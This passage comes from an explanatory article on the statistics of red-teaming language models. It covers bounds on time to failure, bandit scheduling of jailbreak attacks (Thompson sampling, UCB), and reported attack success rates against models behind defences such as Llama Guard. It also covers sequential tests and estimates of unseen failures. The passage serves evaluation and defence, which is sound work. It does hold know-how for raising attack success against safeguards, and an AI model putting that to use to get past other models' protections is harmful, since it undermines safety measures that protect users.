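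However, Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget allocation. PROBE also updates the bounds differently from the simpler rules, and that alone might explain the improvement. The results therefore support the method as a whole, but they do not show that its way of allocating calls is better than an even split.

The data are also less realistic than the phrase "time to success" suggests. For the software tasks, T is the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent fixed the bug. In a second experiment, on searches for medical documents, T is the number of relevant documents for each query, and no agent searched for them. Only the third experiment used dialogues in which an agent helped a model follow instructions until a script confirmed success.

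As in the toxicity experiment, the formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. The guarantee includes an allowance for chance that depends on the number of tasks and on the lowest probability of running any of them. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum probability of 10% and 95% confidence, this allowance is about 25 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 24,000 tasks. A red team with a few hundred scenarios would have to rely on the method's experimental results.

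Lotan and colleagues suggest that the same approach could measure the time until unsafe behaviour or a policy violation. Applying PROBE directly would be a problem because it gives an upper bound, and if 30% of scenarios never fail, no finite upper bound on the time to failure can be right for 90% of them. A red team would normally want a lower bound, as in the first method, updated the way PROBE updates its bound. That combination might suit a company that adds new scenarios every week, but the PROBE experiments don't test it.

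### When the bounds can mislead

The 90% target applies to an average over prompts, and the bounds can be much less reliable for some groups. In the example with 1,000 held-out prompts, the bounds were too high for 4% of the prompts with a bound of 10 and 16% of those with a bound of 100. The overall error rate was exactly 10%, but the prompts that looked safest had the least reliable bounds. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high or low bounds and assuming that 90% still applies to them. Their warning covers an evaluator who skips the scenarios with the highest bounds to save calls for the others.

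An average also depends on the mix of prompts. If real users sent nine prompts of the second kind for every one of the first, the error rate in the same example would rise from 10% to 14.8%, even though no single bound had become worse. This problem especially affects red teams because they choose scenarios for their severity or novelty, not to match what users send, so the bounds describe the red team's own collection. PROBE can adapt when the mix of tasks changes, since its proof does not require tasks to stay similar over time, but it can learn only from the tasks it receives. It would not learn about real users from a stream of invented scenarios.

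False alarms by the judge make the bounds too low, while missed failures make them too high, which is more dangerous. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, even a prompt that never produces an unsafe reply will appear to fail once in 200 tries, and its 90% bound will be 22. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe replies to a prompt with p = 0.001, the bound will be 211 instead of 106, and the chance of an unsafe reply before the bound will be 19% instead of 10%.

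Calibration can't correct either error, because it uses the same judge. Davidov and colleagues treated Detoxify's labels as correct, since people could not have labelled millions of completions, and they recommend studying how such labels affect the bounds. An evaluator running a smaller test could have people check a random sample of the replies the judge marked safe, since any missed failures would be among them.

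The attacker must also stay the same. An attacker who doubled the chance of failure on each try would raise the 10% risk to 19%, just as the judge that misses half the failures does. Jain and colleagues also showed that different attackers find different failures, so a bound calibrated with one attacker does not hold for attackers in general. Switching attacks according to early results introduces a further bias.

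The same attacker may behave differently when the cap changes. Lotan and colleagues assume that the time limit stops the evaluator from observing the rest of a run but doesn't affect what happens before then. The simulated users in Jindal and colleagues' tests paced themselves to the turn cap, which would have violated this assumption. An evaluator who varies the cap should therefore hide it from the attacker, or announce the same maximum every time and stop some conversations early without warning.

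## Using bandits to choose which attack to try next

All three Technion methods keep the attacker fixed and decide only how long each test runs. An evaluator can also use early results to choose the next attack. The usual tool is a bandit, a rule that divides trials among options while learning which work best. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them must spend some coins to find the best machine, and most of those coins go into worse ones.

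### Failures per call

A red team can make each option an attack type combined with a turn limit, so the bandit chooses both the attack and the maximum length of the conversation. Suppose the bookshop tester has three attacks with these invented success rates.

| Attack | Target calls per attempt | Success rate per attempt | Expected failures per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 2% | 20 |
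| Five-turn dialogue | 5 | 15% | 30 |
| Twenty-turn dialogue | 20 | 40% | 20 |

A bandit that compared only success rates per attempt would settle on the twenty-turn dialogue, even though it finds no more failures per call than single prompts do. To get the most failures from a fixed number of calls, the tester has to divide each attack's success rate by the number of calls it uses. Xia, Li and colleagues (2015) prove in *Thompson Sampling for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* that always choosing the option with the highest ratio of expected reward to expected budget use is nearly optimal when the budget is large. With 10,000 calls, the five-turn dialogue would find about 300 failures, and by their bound no other plan would find more than about one extra on average.

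The bandit should compare attacks by failures per call, counting only the calls each attempt actually uses. If every conversation ends at its first failure and a given attack is equally likely to cause a failure at every turn, the twenty-turn dialogue uses 16 calls on average and produces 25 failures per 1,000 calls. The five-turn dialogue produces 32, so it still does better, but by a smaller margin.

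### Three rounds of Thompson sampling

The tester does not know these rates in advance. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, represents what the tester knows about each attack's success rate with a Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues also used for the vulnerability of scenarios. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. After each attempt, the tester adds 1 to that attack's a if it succeeded and 1 to its b if it did not.

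To choose the next attack, the tester draws a random value from each attack's curve, divides it by the number of calls and runs the attack with the highest result. An attack with few attempts has a wide curve, so the value drawn is sometimes high enough for the tester to try that attack again. This rarely happens with an attack that has a long record of refusals.

Suppose single prompts have succeeded once in 40 attempts, five-turn dialogues once in six and twenty-turn dialogues once in two. Their parameters are then (2, 40), (2, 6) and (2, 2). The table shows three invented rounds, with each draw's value per call in brackets.

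| Round | Single prompt | Five turns | Twenty turns | Attack chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% (3.0%) | 31% (6.2%) | 62% (3.1%) | Five turns | Refused: b rises from 6 to 7 |
| 2 | 6.1% (6.1%) | 18% (3.6%) | 44% (2.2%) | Single prompt | Refused: b rises from 40 to 41 |
| 3 | 2.2% (2.2%) | 12% (2.4%) | 71% (3.6%) | Twenty turns | Succeeded: a rises from 2 to 3 |

As the records grow, the curves narrow and the algorithm picks the five-turn dialogue more often. Xia and colleagues prove that the reward lost to worse options grows only with the logarithm of the budget. When the number of queries per attempt varies, their version also draws a random value for that number. *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to choosing several options per round, which would suit software that runs conversations in parallel.

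The starting values favour attacks that use few calls. Before any results, every attack has an expected success rate of 50%, so a single prompt has twenty times as many expected successes per call as a twenty-turn dialogue. The two become equal after about 40 single prompts have been refused. That is only as many calls as two long dialogues, but repeating this for dozens of attack types could use up a small budget in the early rounds.

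### Past results, semantic matching and feedback

Evaluators usually know how well each attack worked on other models or requests. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much feedback adds to this knowledge. The study uses a fixed library of 30 published attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a scheduler orders the attacks, and the test stops at the first success or after five attempts.

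The schedulers use up to three kinds of information: each attack's past success rate on 50 other requests, semantic matching, and feedback from earlier requests in the same test. In semantic matching, GPT-4o reads descriptions of the attacks and the tested model and judges which attacks suit the request. One scheduler combines past rates and feedback through Thompson sampling, using the past rates to set the starting values of a and b.

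The study also tests GPT-5.2 behind three defences. Backtranslation infers the request from the model's reply, which can expose a disguised request. SmoothLLM sends the model several slightly altered copies of each prompt, and Llama Guard screens the exchange with a classifier. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) after one attempt and after five.

| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Past rates only | With semantic matching | With feedback | With both |
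|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 77% | 39% / 79% | 43% / 78% | 44% / 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12% / 62% | 31% / 67% | 25% / 62% | 39% / 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 26% / 55% | 28% / 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3% / 19% | 5% / 28% | 5% / 25% | 14% / 35% |

Without a defence, past success rates account for most of the ASR, and the other information adds at most 3 points after five attempts, which is only three of the 100 requests. Llama Guard makes the old ranking unreliable, as the attack with the best past record drops out of the top ten and the one that was seventh becomes the best. Semantic matching and feedback together then nearly double the five-attempt ASR.

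Feedback made the first attempt worse where the past rates were already good. Thompson sampling lowered the first-attempt ASR from 92% to 86% on DeepSeek and from 59% to 50% on Gemma. This is probably because the study gives the past record the weight of only five attempts. An attack with a past rate of 92% starts with a beta distribution of a = 5.6 and b = 1.4. Draws from that distribution have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so a weaker attack often draws a higher value. A heavier weight would reduce this loss but would also slow learning when a new defence changes the ranking.

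Feedback can make up for much of a missing past record. On GPT-5.2 without past rates, Thompson sampling reached 40% after one attempt and 64% after five, compared with 20% and 55% for semantic matching alone and 5% and 19% for a random order. However, the random order is an unreliable baseline. On DeepSeek it reached 15% after one attempt and 72% after three, while a fresh random order for each request should reach no more than about 45% after three. The study therefore probably used one shuffled order for every request. If so, the apparent value of past rates depends on how lucky that shuffle was.

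The budget is five attempts, but some attacks use far more text than others. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, Thompson sampling needed almost as many attempts per request as the ranking by past rates (2.53 against 2.60), but its attacks used 31% fewer tokens. This reduction was a side effect, because none of the schedulers divides success by token use. GPT-4o's rankings for semantic matching took about 11,900 tokens per request, more than three times as many as the attacks themselves, although about 90% of the input came from a cache.

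### A probing stage and a tournament

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a university team's entry in an Amazon competition where attacking teams tried to make coding assistants produce malicious code or explanations. The attackers could hold a limited number of conversations with each assistant. They could learn its weaknesses in a probing stage, and their successes counted in the tournament that followed.

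To choose a bandit, the team simulated both stages with seven multi-turn attacks. The probing stage divided 200 conversations evenly, which gave each attack 28 or 29. One of four planners then allocated 200 more. Round robin divided them evenly. Epsilon-greedy usually picked the attack with the highest success rate so far, but chose at random 30% of the time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) planner added a bonus to each attack's success rate, with larger bonuses for attacks tried less often, and picked the attack with the highest total. The fourth planner was Thompson sampling.

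| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 82% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Horal and colleagues report the first figure as 78%, but their counts for the seven attacks add up to 164 successes in 200 conversations, or 82%. With this correction, the bandits gain only 2 or 3 points on Llama, which could easily be chance. On Claude, they at least roughly double the success rate. A bandit helps most when the attacks differ widely in strength. On Llama, nearly all of them worked, so the planner's choice mattered little.

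With fewer than 30 conversations per attack in the probing stage, a few lucky results could decide which attack received most of the remaining budget. On Llama, code translation succeeded in 27 of 29 round-robin conversations, the best rate of the seven attacks, but Thompson sampling used it only twice. It gave 121 conversations to code completion and none to two other attacks.

The team chose UCB for the tournaments because it performed well on all three models and kept using a wider range of attacks. In the second tournament, it allocated 200 conversations against each of five assistants, with success rates from 15.5% to 66%. It did not always use the most successful attack most often. Against the first assistant, it allocated 111 conversations to an attack that succeeded 25% of the time and 69 to one that succeeded 43.5% of the time. Against two other assistants, its most-used attack also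 had a lower success rate than another attack it had used at least 40 times, though those differences could be due to chance.

The judge may explain the first case. The official results followed Amazon's annotation rules, while the planner learned from the team's own judges. In tests, the team's judge for malicious code missed a quarter of it, and 12% of the replies it flagged were harmless. If those errors are more common for one attack than another, the bandit will favour the attack whose success the judge overestimates most.

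### Most failures, the best attack or the most kinds of failure

These bandits are designed to maximize the number of successes. An evaluator may instead want to know which single attack is strongest, or how many different ways the model can fail, and each of those goals calls for a different allocation of queries.

To find the strongest attack, the evaluator has to keep testing close competitors even after one moves ahead. If two five-turn attacks succeed 15% and 12% of the time, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 1,000 attempts at each, or 10,000 calls. A bandit designed only to maximize successes gains little by telling them apart, because choosing the weaker one loses only 3 successes per 100 attempts. An evaluator who checks the scores after every round and stops as soon as one attack is significantly ahead will name a false winner too often, unless the stopping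 rule accounts for repeated checks.

The ranking can also change with the number of tries, as it did for TAP and BoN. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit to choose among ten attack styles, such as slang and role play, and tested it on about 100 requests. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of requests with one try and UCB on 29.8%, but with ten tries UCB succeeded on 93.3% and epsilon-greedy on 85.6%. Across six models, epsilon-greedy was ahead on five with one try, and with ten tries UCB was ahead on three, tied on two and behind on one. These rates come from a crude judge that only checks for common refusal phrases.

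A bandit that maximises successes can spend most of the budget rediscovering one weakness. In the simulation on Llama, code completion accounted for 105 of Thompson sampling's 168 successes and 126 of epsilon-greedy's 170. A developer who fixed the weakness behind those conversations might then learn little from the rest. The team also used bandits to choose among ten categories of malicious request. Thompson sampling gave 27% of the conversations to ransomware and 3% to adware, although the four planners' overall success rates differed by only 3.5 percentage points.

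A minimum share for each category prevents this. Suppose a tester has 10,000 calls for ten categories of forbidden behaviour, and each call succeeds with probability 3% in the weakest category and 0.5% in the other nine. The table shows what happens if the tester guarantees each category a minimum number of calls and gives the rest to the weakest one.

| Minimum calls per category | Expected failures | Expected categories with a failure |
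|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 |
| 200 | 255 | 6.7 |
| 500 | 188 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 9.9 |

Setting a minimum of 200 calls reduces the number of failures found by 15% but uncovers nearly six more vulnerable categories. Raising the minimum from 500 to 1,000 more than halves the number of failures found and adds less than one category. The right minimum depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch, since 200 calls have a more than one-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs in 0.5% of calls.

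The tester could also stop rewarding repeats. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines harmful requests and jailbreak tactics from a large public collection. Its bandit never reuses a combination that has succeeded. The paper compares random combination with two versions of the bandit, each run for 10,000 trials.

| Tested model | Random combination | Bandit that explores more | Bandit that exploits more |
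|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Blocking combinations that have already succeeded does little to ensure variety, because the collection allows more than 8 trillion combinations of one request with two tactics. The bandit can replace one tactic with a similar one, and the result counts as new. Zymet and colleagues report that their method also beats random combination on measures of diversity, such as how similar the attacks are to one another. But a developer would still need to group the successful attacks by cause, since 5,000 of them could exploit the same handful of weaknesses.

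### Why a bandit's success rate does not measure risk

The four planners' success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 29% to 70.5%, with the same model, attacks and judges but different mixes of attacks. A bandit's overall success rate therefore measures how well it found the strong attacks, and using it as the model's failure rate will usually overstate how often the model fails. To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator has to first define the mix, for example by giving every attack equal weight, and then average each attack's success rate using those weights.

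Those separate rates have the opposite problem, because they make abandoned attacks look worse than they are. Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time. A tester tries each once, then gives a third attempt to the one that succeeded, or to the first attack if they tie. Half the time, the first attack succeeds on its first try and gets the extra attempt, so its measured rate averages 75%. A quarter of the time, both attacks fail and the first gets the extra attempt, so its rate averages 25%. In the remaining quarter, the first attack fails and the second succeeds, so the first gets no more attempts and its rate stays at zero. Overall, the first attack's measured rate averages 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%.

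An attack that starts with lucky results gets more attempts, which pull its average back towards the truth, while one that starts with unlucky results is often not tried again, so its average stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the average for every option is biased downwards, or at best unbiased, under any rule that favours options with better results and meets one further condition. Epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling are all such rules. In simulations with five options and 100 rounds, at least three options had averages below their true values in 59–74% of runs, depending on the algorithm.

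An attack that finishes first has often had good luck, so its measured success rate still tends to be too high if the evaluator singles it out afterwards. If the evaluator instead names an attack in advance, the measured rate will be too low on average.

The problem is worse when an attack has been tried only a few times. In the second RedTWIZ tournament, one attack failed in all three of its conversations with the first assistant, and UCB used the remaining 197 conversations for other attacks. Three failures in three attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%.

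Stopping at the first success adds another bias, which would affect the records in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*. The second attack is tried only on requests where the first failed. Suppose each of two attacks succeeds on 80% of 50 easy requests and 10% of 50 hard ones, or 45% overall. The first succeeds on 45 requests, leaving 10 easy and 45 hard ones. The second then succeeds on an average of 12.5 of those 55, or 23%, so it looks about half as strong as the first.

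Nie and colleagues test several corrections in simulation. The simplest is to run each chosen option twice and use only the first result to guide the bandit, so the second results give an unbiased estimate. In runs of 8 to 40 rounds, this raised the average squared error by 1–35%, because the estimate uses only half the data. Inverse-probability weighting, which the Technion methods use, also removed the bias, but its squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the raw averages. A third method, which models the bandit's choices, reduced both the bias and the error, but the evaluator has to know the exact selection rule and add randomness to it.

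### Allocating attempts for an estimate

An evaluator who mainly wants an accurate failure rate should put attempts where the results are most uncertain, which is often not where failures are most common. If category h makes up a share W of the scenarios, has failure rate p and receives n attempts, the variance of the overall estimate is the sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over all categories. For a fixed total, this is smallest when

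n is proportional to W × √[p(1 − p)].

This is Neyman allocation. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, which is largest when half the attempts fail. If attempts in some categories use more calls, the evaluator also divides by the square root of the number of calls per attempt, as in the optimised allocation of Davidov and colleagues.

Suppose three equally common categories have failure rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, so the true overall rate is 20.3%. The table compares three ways to divide 900 attempts among them. Each division is fixed in advance, so adaptive choice introduces no bias.

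| Attempts per category | Expected failures | Failures divided by attempts | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 850 (most failures) | 428 | 48% | 2.2 points |
| 300, 300, 300 (equal) | 183 | 20.3% | 1.1 points |
| 100, 300, 500 (Neyman) | 281 | 31% | 1.0 point |

The allocation that finds the most failures gives the least precise estimate. Neyman allocation is only slightly more precise than an equal split here, but it finds 98 more failures. In both unequal splits, the raw rate is far too high, so the evaluator has to average the three categories' rates instead.

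The evaluator does not know the failure rates beforehand, and estimating them from a small pilot is risky. If a category shows no failures in 20 attempts, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula would give it no further attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* by adding 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. Since a standard deviation here cannot exceed 0.5, no group of questions gets more than about 1.7 times as many attempts per question as another.

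One method predicts the uncertainty from a smaller model's answers instead of a pilot on the tested model. Because the allocation is fixed before the tested model's results are known, the weighted estimate stays unbiased even when the smaller model predicts poorly. In tests on knowledge and image benchmarks, the method needed 22.9% fewer labelled answers on average than random sampling for the same precision. A red team could use the previous version of a chatbot as the smaller model, but the reduction may not be the same for rare safety failures.

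Another goal is to make the least accurate of several estimates as accurate as possible. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) does this for automated judges that give varying scores to the same reply. The method gives each reply a number of ratings proportional to the variance of its scores, whereas Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation. It starts with an equal number of ratings for every reply, then repeatedly rates whichever reply has the largest ratio of variance to number of ratings. It uses a cautious upper estimate of each variance so that it does not stop rating a reply too soon after a few identical scores.

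In simulations with 1,000 replies, the largest error after 50,000 ratings was close to that of an even split after 100,000. But the first stage, which rates every reply equally often, took 20,164 ratings, about 20 per reply, so an evaluator with a budget of 10,000 would not have reached the adaptive stage. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices, so the evaluator also has to decide which judge should rate each reply.

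Equal accuracy across categories is a poor goal when some failures are rare. In the example with three categories, allocation by variance would give them 25, 232 and 643 attempts, with a standard error of 2 percentage points each. That error is acceptable for a failure rate of 50% but too large to be useful for a rate of 1%. An evaluator who cares about a rare and severe failure should set the precision for that category separately.

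For a team that mainly wants to find failures, a reserved random sample is simpler than any of these corrections. The team could spend 2,000 of its 10,000 calls on 400 five-turn conversations, with scenarios and attacks drawn at random from a mix fixed beforehand. If each conversation used a different scenario, the team could measure a failure rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. The bandit can learn from these conversations before it allocates the other 8,000 calls, but the team has to leave the results of those later calls out of the estimate.

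## When to stop testing and what a clean result proves

An evaluator decides when to stop each conversation and when to stop the whole test. Stopping a conversation at its first failure or at the turn cap limits what the evaluator can learn about later turns. Stopping the test determines how many conversations the result is based on. A bookshop tester who plans 200 conversations of at most fifty turns has made both decisions in advance. If the tester instead keeps adding conversations until the results look convincing, ordinary statistical tests no longer have their stated error rates.

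### Checking the results too often

Suppose the bookshop's owner will tolerate a chatbot that gives away an ending in 1% of conversations, and the tester wants to know whether this one does so more often. In an ordinary significance test, the tester calculates how often a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1% would produce at least as many failures as the test found. If that would happen 5% of the time or less, the tester concludes that the chatbot's failure rate is above 1%. If the tester does this only once, after a number of conversations fixed in advance, they will wrongly reach that conclusion about a 1% chatbot at most 5% of the time.

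Now suppose the tester repeats the calculation after every conversation and stops at the first significant result. One failure in the first five conversations is enough, and so are two in the first 35, three in the first 82, four in the first 137 or five in the first 198. Each of these results has a probability of at most 5%, but any one of them would cause a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm within 200 conversations is 14%, and it keeps growing after that. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who never stops checking is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

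### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets the tester check the results after every observation. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) traces the method to quality control, where each inspection costs money.

Suppose the tester wants to decide whether the chatbot fails in 1% or 5% of conversations, with a 5% chance of error either way. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at 5% than at 1%. It starts at 1. A clean conversation multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The tester accepts 5% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts 1% when it falls to 1/19.

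| Failures so far | Accept 5% if clean conversations number at most | Accept 1% when clean conversations reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 111 |
| 2 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 45 | 189 |
| 4 | 84 | 228 |

Each failure cancels out about 39 clean conversations. With fifty-turn conversations, the quickest route to accepting 1% uses 3,600 of the tester's 10,000 calls.

A test of fixed size with the same error limits needs 181 conversations. Wald's test needs about 112 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 78 if it is 5%. It takes longer at rates in between, averaging about 160 conversations at 2.5%. Some tests run far beyond that, so the tester should also set a maximum number of conversations and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

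Accepting 1% also doesn't show that the true rate is 1% or lower, because the test compares only two rates. After 72 clean conversations, the true rate could be as high as 4.1% at 95% confidence.

### Betting against the hypothesis of safety

Wald's tester can check as often as necessary because the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true failure rate is 1%, one conversation multiplies the ratio on average by 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) + 0.01 × 5 = 1. A gambler who starts with one pound and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 pounds. If the chance were higher, the gambler would hold more than one pound on average, and the game would not be fair. The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives as the reason such tests remain valid under any stopping rule.

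An e-process turns this into a general method. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the chatbot is safe, meaning that its failure rate is at most p₀. After each trial, the tester multiplies the stake by

1 + k(X − p₀),

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and k is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1/p₀. If the hypothesis is true, the stake cannot grow on average. The tester rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, that is 20.

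With p₀ = 1% and k = 4.04, a failure multiplies the stake by 5 and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.96, as in Wald's test. A larger k makes the stake grow more after a failure and shrink more after a clean conversation. With k = 20, a failure in the first conversation is enough to reject the hypothesis, but ten clean conversations would reduce the stake to 0.11. The tester can change k between trials as long as each bet depends only on past results, a condition that *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) builds into its formula. The tester can also stop for any reason. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can read price charts, lists "the budget ran out" as a valid one.

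To show that a chatbot is safe, the tester bets in the opposite direction, against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least p₀, and multiplies the stake by 1 + k(p₀ − X) after each conversation. If p₀ is 5% and k is as large as possible, the stake reaches 20 after 59 clean conversations, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. With k = 0.5, the stake takes 122 clean conversations to reach 20, and one failure adds only about 26 more.

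### When a single turn can count as a trial

These bets are fair only if the hypothesis limits the chance of failure on the next trial, given everything that has happened so far. Whole conversations meet this condition if each starts fresh and the tester draws its scenario independently from the same pool. Limiting only the average failure rate per turn does not meet the condition.

Suppose a chatbot fails at every turn in 1% of its ten-turn conversations and never fails in the others, so its average failure rate per turn is 1%. If a tester bets on single turns with p₀ = 1% and k = 4.04, each failure multiplies the stake by 5, and the ten failures in a bad conversation multiply it by almost ten million. This causes a false alarm whenever the first bad conversation is among the first 32, which happens more than a quarter of the time. Running the conversations in random order does not help,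 because the ten failures still come together. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* therefore treats each whole episode as one unit when results within an episode depend on one another.

Betting turn by turn is valid if the hypothesis limits the hazard at every turn, whatever came before, as in "the chance of a failure at the next turn is never above 0.1%". The attacker can then adapt freely, and a bandit can choose the attacks, because the hypothesis covers every message they could send. Rejecting that example hypothesis shows that the hazard exceeded 0.1% on at least one turn.

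This approach cannot show that whole conversations are safe. The tester would have to bet against the hypothesis that every turn has a hazard of at least 0.1%, and winning that bet would show only that some turns have a lower hazard. The constructed chatbot with the rising hazard has such turns early on but is dangerous by turn fifty. Without an assumption about later turns, the tester can put an upper limit on that risk only by running whole fifty-turn conversations.

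### Adaptive audits

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes for audits in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's accuracy is below a set threshold. The audit tests two hypotheses together. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the auditor has found evidence of one. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will have settled on a failure mode by observation m, and rejecting it means the model has passed this audit.

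The choice of m determines how thorough the audit has to be. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation m, no valid test can reject a false auditor's null more often than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find something. A model can therefore fail the audit early, but it can't pass before observation m.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model that was accurate in biology and physics but weak in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness needed as few as 15 to 25 questions to prove it. Auditors who had to discover it needed more, but the adaptive ones succeeded much more often than those who followed a fixed sampling plan. Under the fixed plans, the flawed model frequently passed. They warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof that the model has no weak spots, when the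 audit was too weak to find them.

They also audited a real system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the least accurate ones.

These audits need few observations partly because the weaknesses are large. In the most severe simulation, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, against a threshold of 85%. A red team trying to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one will need far more observations, as Wald's test shows. The method is still useful to a red team whose bandit keeps changing attacks, because an e-process can test whether every attack type has a failure rate below some limit.

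### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator may want to estimate a rate rather than test a hypothesis about it. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) does this by running a separate bet against each possible value of a model's accuracy. The values whose stakes have not yet reached 20 form a range called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, the true accuracy stays inside this range throughout the test, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't have this guarantee if the evaluator decides when to stop after seeing the results.

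Hsu and Shekhar simulated new models answering 500 questions and stopped when the range narrowed to a target width of between 5 and 15 percentage points. They compared choosing questions at random with rules that used earlier models' answers to pick informative ones. The number of questions saved depended on the target width and on how closely the new model resembled the earlier ones, and no rule was best in every case. Random choice, which a red team can use without past results, was often competitive. Hsu and Shekhar caution that their simplified procedure checks only a grid of possible values and so does not have the 95% guarantee in general, though coverage in their simulations was consistent with it.

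Pilditch, at the UK AI Security Institute, reports more concrete savings from a similar idea. The institute's software, optstop, ends a test when a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with prior assumptions, is narrow enough. With a target width of 5 percentage points, it cut 57–97% of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each of nine tests. For pass-or-fail scores, which are closest to red-team results, the range was 59–84%. The average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

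A target width of 5 points is too coarse for rare failures. With a flat prior, testing could stop after 68 clean trials, but a failure rate of 1% would produce 68 clean trials about half the time. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, which would raise the number of clean trials needed from 68 to 348. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

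The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch replies that the stopping rule guarantees the intervals' width but not their error rate. A guaranteed width may be enough for comparing capabilities, but an evaluator who has to certify a maximum failure rate needs a guaranteed error rate.

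### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

A developer who fixes each failure as it appears may care more about how often users will meet a new kind of failure than about the overall failure rate. The Good–Turing method, published in 1953, estimates this from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a tester holds 200 conversations and sees four kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is 4/200, or 2%.

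*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process to put an upper bound on this chance. A developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough. The method works by betting that the test will find few new kinds of failure. Because a test usually finds many at first, staking everything on that bet from the start would lead to ruin, so the method divides the stake among bets that begin at different times and have different sizes.

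The method was tested on records of real users working with coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The true chance of seeing a new kind fell from about 15% to below 10% over 3,000 sessions. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. A developer who grouped failures more broadly would probably need fewer sessions, since most new failures would then count as familiar kinds.

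Relying mostly on an automated judge can make the test longer. When an automated judge labelled every session and a trusted one checked only some of them, the number of trusted labels fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. This is worthwhile if people do the trusted labelling and sessions cost little to run, but not if each session is a fifty-turn conversation.

Li and colleagues run every session to its end, but suggest that future work could also stop a session early once it looks unlikely to show anything new, as some methods for estimating failure rates already do. They acknowledge that their bound ignores how harmful each failure is. If there is a 1% chance of seeing something new, it could be a harmless formatting error or a catastrophe, and no amount of sampling can rule out a catastrophe that is rare enough.

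### What zero failures rule out

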